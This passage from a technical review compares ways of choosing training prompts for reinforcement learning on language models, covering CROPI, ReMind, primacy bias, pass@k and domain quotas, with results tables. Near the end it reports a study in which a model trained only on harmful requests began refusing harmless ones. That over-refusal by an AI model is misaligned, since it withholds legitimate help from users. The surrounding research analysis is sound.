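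| Training problems | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 47,000 | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Random 10%, redrawn each phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Top 10% by p(1 − p), chosen once before training | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| CROPI's 10%, reselected each phase | 69.5% | 70.3% |

Training on a random 10% of the problems did worse than training on the full set, so CROPI's gain didn't come from using fewer problems. Choosing problems once by reward variance gave no lasting benefit, as expected when pass rates change during training.

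CROPI also stayed ahead at equal training time, by 0.9 points after 12 and 18 hours and 0.6 after 24. However, it uses information that plain GRPO lacks, because the validation problems come from the same benchmarks as the test problems. The reported selection times cover only the gradient calculations and leave out generating the several answers to every training problem that the method needs before it can begin. The problems it ranked highest for MATH had current pass rates of 0.75 to 0.87, well above the usual target of 0.5.

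Other studies also report faster learning with little difference in final performance. *GanitLLM* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in Bengali and compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ordered the problems by difficulty. The two versions reached nearly the same accuracy at every model size, but ordinary GRPO took 3.8 to 5.6 times as many steps to reach its best checkpoint, for example 2,300 instead of 600. The speed-up is probably less precise than these figures suggest, because the highest point on a flat learning curve can fall almost anywhere.

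*Prompt replay* reused prompts with pass rates near 0.5. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, but with heavy reuse it levelled off earlier and the baseline eventually caught up. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) found that MoPPS and a similar difficulty-based sampler learned faster than uniform sampling without the extra time that dynamic sampling takes.

### Evidence from larger models

Comparisons above 4B parameters are fewer, and none is as carefully controlled. *Where to Start, How to Move* (2026) trained agents to use software tools and gave plain GRPO and DAPO the same number of generated rollouts. The table shows the average success rate over three attempts.

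| Model size | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.3% | 19.7% |
| 4B | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| 8B | 52.0% | 58.7% |

The 8B result suggests that the benefit of dynamic sampling can outweigh the compute used on discarded rollouts. But the large loss at 4B doesn't fit a benefit that grows steadily with model size, so variation between runs may explain much of the pattern.

*CuSearch* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points from removing zero-variance groups when training agents that search for information. The runs with and without the filter both generated 192 rollouts per step, because the filter didn't replace the groups it removed. The gain is surprisingly large for a change that mostly rescales the gradient, and Khatri and colleagues found no clear change in the final pass rate when they ran a long test of such a filter with an 8B model.

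CROPI's published figures allow a rough comparison at equal time on a 7B model. After 600 steps, CROPI led plain GRPO by 1.2 points on the benchmarks it targeted. But selection took 2.6 hours for every 9.6 hours of training, so if a training step takes equally long in both methods, CROPI would have completed only about 470 steps when plain GRPO finished 600. Interpolating between the reported scores gives CROPI a lead of about 0.7 points at that time.

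GRESO halved the training time of a 7B model compared with dynamic sampling. This doesn't show that GRESO would beat plain GRPO, because dynamic sampling may itself be less efficient than plain GRPO, as Singh and colleagues found with small models.

The 35B model of Shen and colleagues is the largest with a nearly fair comparison. The comparison is nearly fair because both runs trained the critic used to select prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt, selection raised the score by 1.5 points, but the runs were not repeated, so we can't tell how much of that gain is due to chance.

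## Forgetting, unsolved problems and lost data coverage

Most of these comparisons measure average accuracy, which can rise even as the model starts failing problems it used to solve. Selecting prompts with pass rates near 0.5 means the model trains little on prompts it has mastered or hardly ever solves. If those prompts come mostly from one subject, that subject can drop out of training altogether.

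### How a mastered prompt can slip

A mastered prompt gives all-correct groups, so it has no reward gradient of its own. But all prompts share the same parameters, so updates from other prompts still change how the model answers it. The earlier formula ∇p = p(1 − p)(S − F) shows by how much. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is simply S − F, the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. If the other prompts move the parameters by a small step Δθ, then

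change in log-odds ≈ (S − F) · Δθ

The pass rate rises if the step points the same way as the contrast, which often happens when the other problems are similar, and falls if it points the opposite way. Without a KL penalty, no term in the loss for that prompt counteracts the drop.

A fall of 1 in the log-odds lowers a pass rate of 0.99 only to 0.97, but it lowers 0.9 to 0.77. Training can also reverse the drop, provided the trainer still generates rollouts for the prompt. At a pass rate of 0.9, a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures 57% of the time, so a prompt that slips to that level soon provides a gradient again. Dynamic sampling keeps this correction available because it tests each prompt again whenever it comes up. Pre-generation selection makes the correction less reliable, and permanently removing a prompt prevents it.

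### Measuring what a model forgets

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, use the term *correct-set turnover* for the movement of prompts into and out of mastery. If Mₜ is the set of prompts whose rollouts are all correct at step t, and Mₜ₊Δ is the same set Δ steps later, then

retention = |Mₜ ∩ Mₜ₊Δ| / |Mₜ|

and regression is 1 − retention. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, and generated new rollouts for prompts that had earlier given an all-correct group. Of 1,275 such reviews, 269 (21%) gave a mixed group.

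Luck in the earlier group could account for this whole figure, since a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 gives a mixed group of eight 22% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model forgot a fifth of what it had mastered. The reviews also come from a run that used the researchers' remedy for forgetting, so the model might regress more in ordinary training.

*MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster loss. With 16 rollouts per prompt, mastered prompts, those with all 16 rollouts correct, grew to about a quarter of each batch, and their average accuracy was only about 95% one training step later. But this drop could occur without any forgetting. If every pass rate is equally likely beforehand, a prompt with 16 successes in 16 attempts has an expected pass rate of 17/18, or 94.4%. Generating a second group of rollouts from the unchanged model would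 show how much of the drop comes from forgetting.

Qin and colleagues avoid this problem with a delay experiment. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed a set of mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, then compared how many prompts still had 16 correct rollouts out of 16. Retention was lower with delayed review, the gap grew with the delay, and retention improved once the prompts came back. Luck in the original groups can't explain the gap, because both versions used the same prompts. But the immediate version also gave the model extra practice on those prompts, so the gap combines the benefit of practice with the harm from neglect.

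### ReMind

Their remedy, ReMind, schedules reviews during training:

1. When a new prompt gives an all-correct group, add it to a queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth step, take 10% of the batch from the front of the queue.
3. Generate new rollouts for these prompts and train on them as usual.
4. Remove a reviewed prompt from the queue if all its rollouts are correct. Otherwise, send it to the back.

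Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts and replace new ones, so the number of rollouts per step stays the same. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks with images and text. The two random controls also used about 2% of their prompts for review.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.88% |
| GRPO | 60.25% |
| GRPO with review of random mastered prompts | 62.40% |
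| GRPO with review of random earlier prompts | 62.92% |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06% |
| DAPO | 61.02% |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46% |

ReMind gained 3.81 points over GRPO and 3.44 over DAPO. But reviewing earlier prompts at random was enough to gain 2.67 of the 3.81 points, and restricting the random choice to mastered prompts made the result slightly worse. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on finding mastered prompts on which the model has since got worse.

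The size of the gain is also hard to explain. Of 1,975 logged reviews, 434 produced a group with at least one incorrect response, which is less than 0.4% of the roughly 115,000 groups in a run of 450 steps. It would be surprising if so few groups more than doubled the improvement from training. Three more runs with ReMind averaged between 64.1% and 64.3%, so its score is reproducible, but the comparison relies on a single GRPO run that may have been unusually poor.

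Qin and colleagues also ran 64 attempts on each of 700 validation problems. The table groups the problems by the untrained model's pass rate. The last two columns show the share of problems on which the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

| Untrained pass rate | Problems | Untrained | GRPO | ReMind | Worse after GRPO | Worse after ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0.0% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
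| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 68.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| Over 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

Plain GRPO lost only 0.3 points on the problems the model had mastered from the start. Declines were most common among problems it had rarely solved, although some of these declines must be sampling noise. ReMind helped most on problems between these two extremes.

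A later check of prompts that had passed a review supports the same conclusion. Under plain GRPO, 15.3% of them no longer had 16 correct rollouts out of 16, compared with 11.5% under ReMind. If every prompt had the same pass rate, that rate would be 99.0% under GRPO and 99.2% under ReMind. The figures could also mean that the model had completely forgotten how to solve a few prompts and could still solve the rest.

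### Removing easy prompts for good

Khatri and colleagues do the opposite of ReMind. They permanently remove prompts once the recorded pass rate reaches 0.9, on the assumption that a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy. They report that removal raised the level at which the pass-rate curve flattened out. But restoring the easy prompts in their longer tests hardly changed the final level, so the lasting benefit was mainly in efficiency. There was no sign that removal did any harm. A large loss on easy problems would have lowered the validation score, because the validation problems were a random sample of the same collection.

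*ReNCE* removes prompts at a lower threshold, a pass rate above 0.8, which makes mistaken removals more likely. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 will have at least seven correct rollouts out of eight about a quarter of the time. If its pass rate stayed at 0.7 and a single group were enough to remove it, the trainer would drop it within five passes about three times in four.

As a compromise, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters out problems with all-correct or all-wrong groups after each pass through the mathematics data, then readmits some at random. Each hard problem returns with a probability of 10%, since the model may learn to solve it, and each easy one with a probability of 1%, since the model may forget it. About 90% of the training samples then give a useful gradient, and the paper reports that accuracy became much more stable, especially late in training.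 It doesn't isolate the effect of the readmission rates.

Over five further passes, a hard problem would have a 41% chance of returning at least once, but an easy one would have only a 5% chance, so its removal is nearly permanent. If the filter has removed 5,000 easy problems, though, about 50 return on each pass. That may be enough to maintain skills that many of them share, but not to preserve the model's ability to solve each one.

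The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SRPO, which filters even more unevenly. After each pass, it drops prompts whose rollouts were all correct but keeps every prompt whose rollouts were all wrong, in case the model solves some of them later.

The benefits of review and of permanent removal may be compatible. Khatri and colleagues removed mathematics problems but continued training on many others that probably used the same skills. Updates from similar problems can raise or lower a removed problem's pass rate. Small losses would also be hard to see in their results. If 30% of the validation problems slipped from a pass rate of 0.99 to 0.97, the average would fall by 0.006, well within their error margin of 0.02.

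They also trained for several passes, so every remaining prompt came up again. The ReMind experiments used a single pass, so plain GRPO never repeated a prompt, and reviewing random earlier prompts brought most of the gain. Repetition may therefore matter more than mastery. However, a second full pass of GRPO ended at a validation accuracy of 0.497, compared with 0.539 for one pass with ReMind, which counts against this explanation. Measuring the removed prompts again at the end of training would be a more direct test.

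### Problems the model rarely solves

Selecting prompts with pass rates near 0.5 gives the model few chances to learn from hard problems. Under a rule proportional to p(1 − p), a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 is selected 8% as often as one at 0.5, and its eight rollouts include a success only 15% of the time. For every ten times a medium prompt is selected, the hard one therefore produces about 0.12 mixed groups (those with both successes and failures) on average. A strict band excludes the hard prompt completely until practice on other problems raises its pass rate, so the model may never train on it if skills don't transfer from easier problems.

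Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest that transfer is limited. *Primacy bias* is a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems and found that it improved mostly on easy ones. They then trained separate models on the easy and hard problems. The table shows pass@128 (the share of test problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) after 512 training steps.

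| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems did better than training on the full set on all three benchmarks. However, its average gain over the untrained model was only 0.1 points, and its gain on MATH-500 was one problem out of 500. The table therefore shows that training on hard problems preserved the range of problems the model could solve, but gives only weak evidence that it widened that range.

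A separate analysis gives better support for widening. On test problems that the untrained model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily during training on hard problems, but not during training on the full set. Some rise would occur by luck, because a problem with a pass rate of 0.5% has about an even chance of showing no success in 128 attempts, and the model may then solve it in another 128. But this applies to both runs, so luck alone wouldn't explain the difference between them.

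When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 declined and the model gradually forgot easy problems. They found the same pattern in a small handwritten-digit classifier, whose earlier training they could control. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others. GRPO on the rare digits initially increased the range of digits it could recognise, then reduced that range as errors on the common digits grew.

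Their explanation is that this kind of training stays close to the original model and mostly reuses its existing features. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, a linear approximation around the starting model closely reproduced the trained model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained on worked examples, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. These results fit the idea that hard problems need larger changes and therefore more training. But a linear approximation works well for any small change, so the results don't show that the changes made by reinforcement learning are too small to teach hard problems.

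The experiment compares extreme choices of data and includes no selector that aims for 0.5. Its hard set would also be difficult to copy, because the researchers first removed problems that the model still couldn't solve after training, and a trainer can't identify those in advance. The removal matters because a hard set may otherwise mix problems that the model sometimes solves with problems it never solves, and only the former can supply successes to learn from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted problems by the results of eight attempts and found that easy and medium problems together gave better results than the full set.

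### What pass@k adds

For one problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average single-answer accuracy has risen from 26% to 45%, but its average pass@128 has fallen from 96% to 50% because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

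Pass@k also misses some forgetting. At k = 128, a problem with p = 0.05 still scores 99.9%, so the score barely changes when p falls from 0.9 to 0.05. It drops noticeably only when p is near 0.01, where it is 72%. The decline in pass@128 that Nguyen and colleagues report must therefore come from problems whose p fell almost to zero, not from easy problems that became somewhat less reliable. Many of the lost problems were probably hard for the model to begin with. In the ReMind experiments, too, the largest share of declines was among problems that the untrained model solved no more than 10% of the time. Apart from unsolved problems, these are also the ones that selecting prompts near p = 0.5 is most likely to leave out.

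There is little direct evidence on whether such selection lowers pass@k. In the preregistered comparison by Singh and colleagues, the filter did not visibly lower pass@8, but eight attempts are too few to show whether the model stopped solving problems it had solved about 1% of the time.

### When a whole domain drops out

A pass-rate rule can also change the mix of subjects, even though it doesn't take subject into account. Suppose half of the training prompts are mathematics problems with a pass rate of 0.4, and the other half test instruction-following and have a pass rate of 0.97. With eight rollouts per prompt, instruction-following would receive the following shares under several rules.

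| Rule | Share of rollouts | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 18% |
| In proportion to p(1 − p) | 11% | 3% |
| Only pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal numbers of mixed groups | 82% | 50% |

A strict band removes instruction-following prompts from the batch. If later mathematics updates lower the pass rate on those prompts to 0.7, a selector that relies on past results won't detect the change.

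*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of skew in a 3B model trained on number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, a set of tasks in which the model infers a rule from examples. ARC had a much higher rate of zero-variance groups than the logic puzzles, and its share of the training batches fell below its intended weight. The filter removed prompts from a weak domain, probably because every answer was wrong in most of its groups. Ramesh and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling biases the batch towards tasks with fewer zero-variance groups. This is true of the number of groups, but by the earlier proof the filter leaves the relative size of each task's expected reward gradient as it was in plain GRPO, where the skew was already present.

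Whether a model keeps a skill it has stopped training on seems to depend on what it trains on instead. Nemotron-Cascade trains models on one domain at a time. During the mathematics stage, the 8B model that can answer with or without extended reasoning lost at most one point on any of the reported benchmarks. But in an earlier stage, which rewarded answers that people prefer, its score on IFEval, a test of strict instruction-following, fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict between the rewards for preferred answers and for instruction-following. Later training on instruction-following raised the score to 90.4%.

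Ramesh and colleagues found that when they trained a model on one task family after another, the results depended on the order and the model tended to lose earlier skills. With the best order, accuracy on the weakest task was 41.1%, compared with 46.3% for their own method, which trained on all the tasks together.

No study seems to have measured how variance-based filtering changes the share of safety prompts in the training data, or the share of each topic within a subject, but there is reason to worry about safety prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that when a model trained only on harmful requests, the reward quickly reached its ceiling and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance. A variance filter applied to this mixture would probably discard many of the harmful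 requests once the model reliably refused them, but keep harmless ones whose graded helpfulness rewards still varied. Training would then consist mostly of prompts where compliance earns reward. Whether this weakens refusals is untested.

### Safeguards for data coverage

The simplest safeguard is an exploration floor, a small share of each batch drawn at random from the whole training set. GRESO's floor, which applies only to its base rates, is weaker. With a batch of 256 and a floor of 5%, about 13 prompts per step are drawn at random. In a training set of 50,000, each prompt would be drawn this way only about once in 3,900 steps. A floor can therefore reveal a broad decline but can't protect every prompt. Drawing the random prompts separately from each domain would make small domains harder to miss.

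Smooth weights avoid the hard edges of a band. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason for DARE's sampling rule, which they expect to reduce forgetting while still exposing the model to hard prompts. Relative to a prompt at p = 0.5, the chance of selection is

(4p(1 − p))^(κ/2)

where κ controls how strongly the rule favours the middle. At κ = 2, a prompt with p = 0.05 has 19% of the chance of a medium one. At κ = 8 it has 0.1%, so a smooth rule with a high κ excludes the ends almost as firmly as a band does.

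Scheduled review is the most direct way to keep a model from forgetting prompts it has mastered, but more review isn't necessarily better. ReMind scored 64.1% when reviews made up 2% of the prompts and 62.8% when they made up 10%, perhaps because the extra reviews displaced too many new prompts. Putting prompts back in the queue after they had passed a review didn't help either.

A trainer can also limit drift on mastered prompts before the model starts failing them. MCPO keeps these prompts in the batch and adds a penalty when the probability of a token in their answers changes by more than about 1% between updates. Liao and colleagues report that, with an 8B model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0% with DAPO to 44.6% with MCPO, and pass@8 rose from 64.8% to 70.1%. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 40.4%, while removing MCPO's other change, extra weight on prompts with pass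 rates above 0.5, lowered it only to 44.2%. These differences may be partly due to chance because the test is so small. The penalty also requires generating rollouts for mastered prompts, which pre-generation selection is meant to avoid.

Quotas are the usual way to preserve the mixture of subjects. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) chooses a domain with a fixed probability, then a prompt within it, favouring prompts near a target pass rate that moves from 0.8 to 0.2 during training. Difficulty therefore can't change how often each domain is sampled, although it still affects how many mixed groups the domain produces. The mixture can also become unbalanced when some domains finish their rollouts faster than others. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) corrects for this by raising the sampling probability of domains that have fallen behind their target share.

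Ramesh and colleagues apply the quota to mixed groups instead, generating more rollouts for domains where such groups are rare. In the two-domain example, this requires generating 2.8 groups for every mixed one, compared with 1.7 under ordinary dynamic sampling. They therefore limit both the oversampling and the number of attempts. Their full method, which also shifts weight towards weak or slowly improving tasks, raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO and by about 6 over DAPO. In a test with nine tasks, emphasizing the weakest one more raised its accuracy further but lowered the average.
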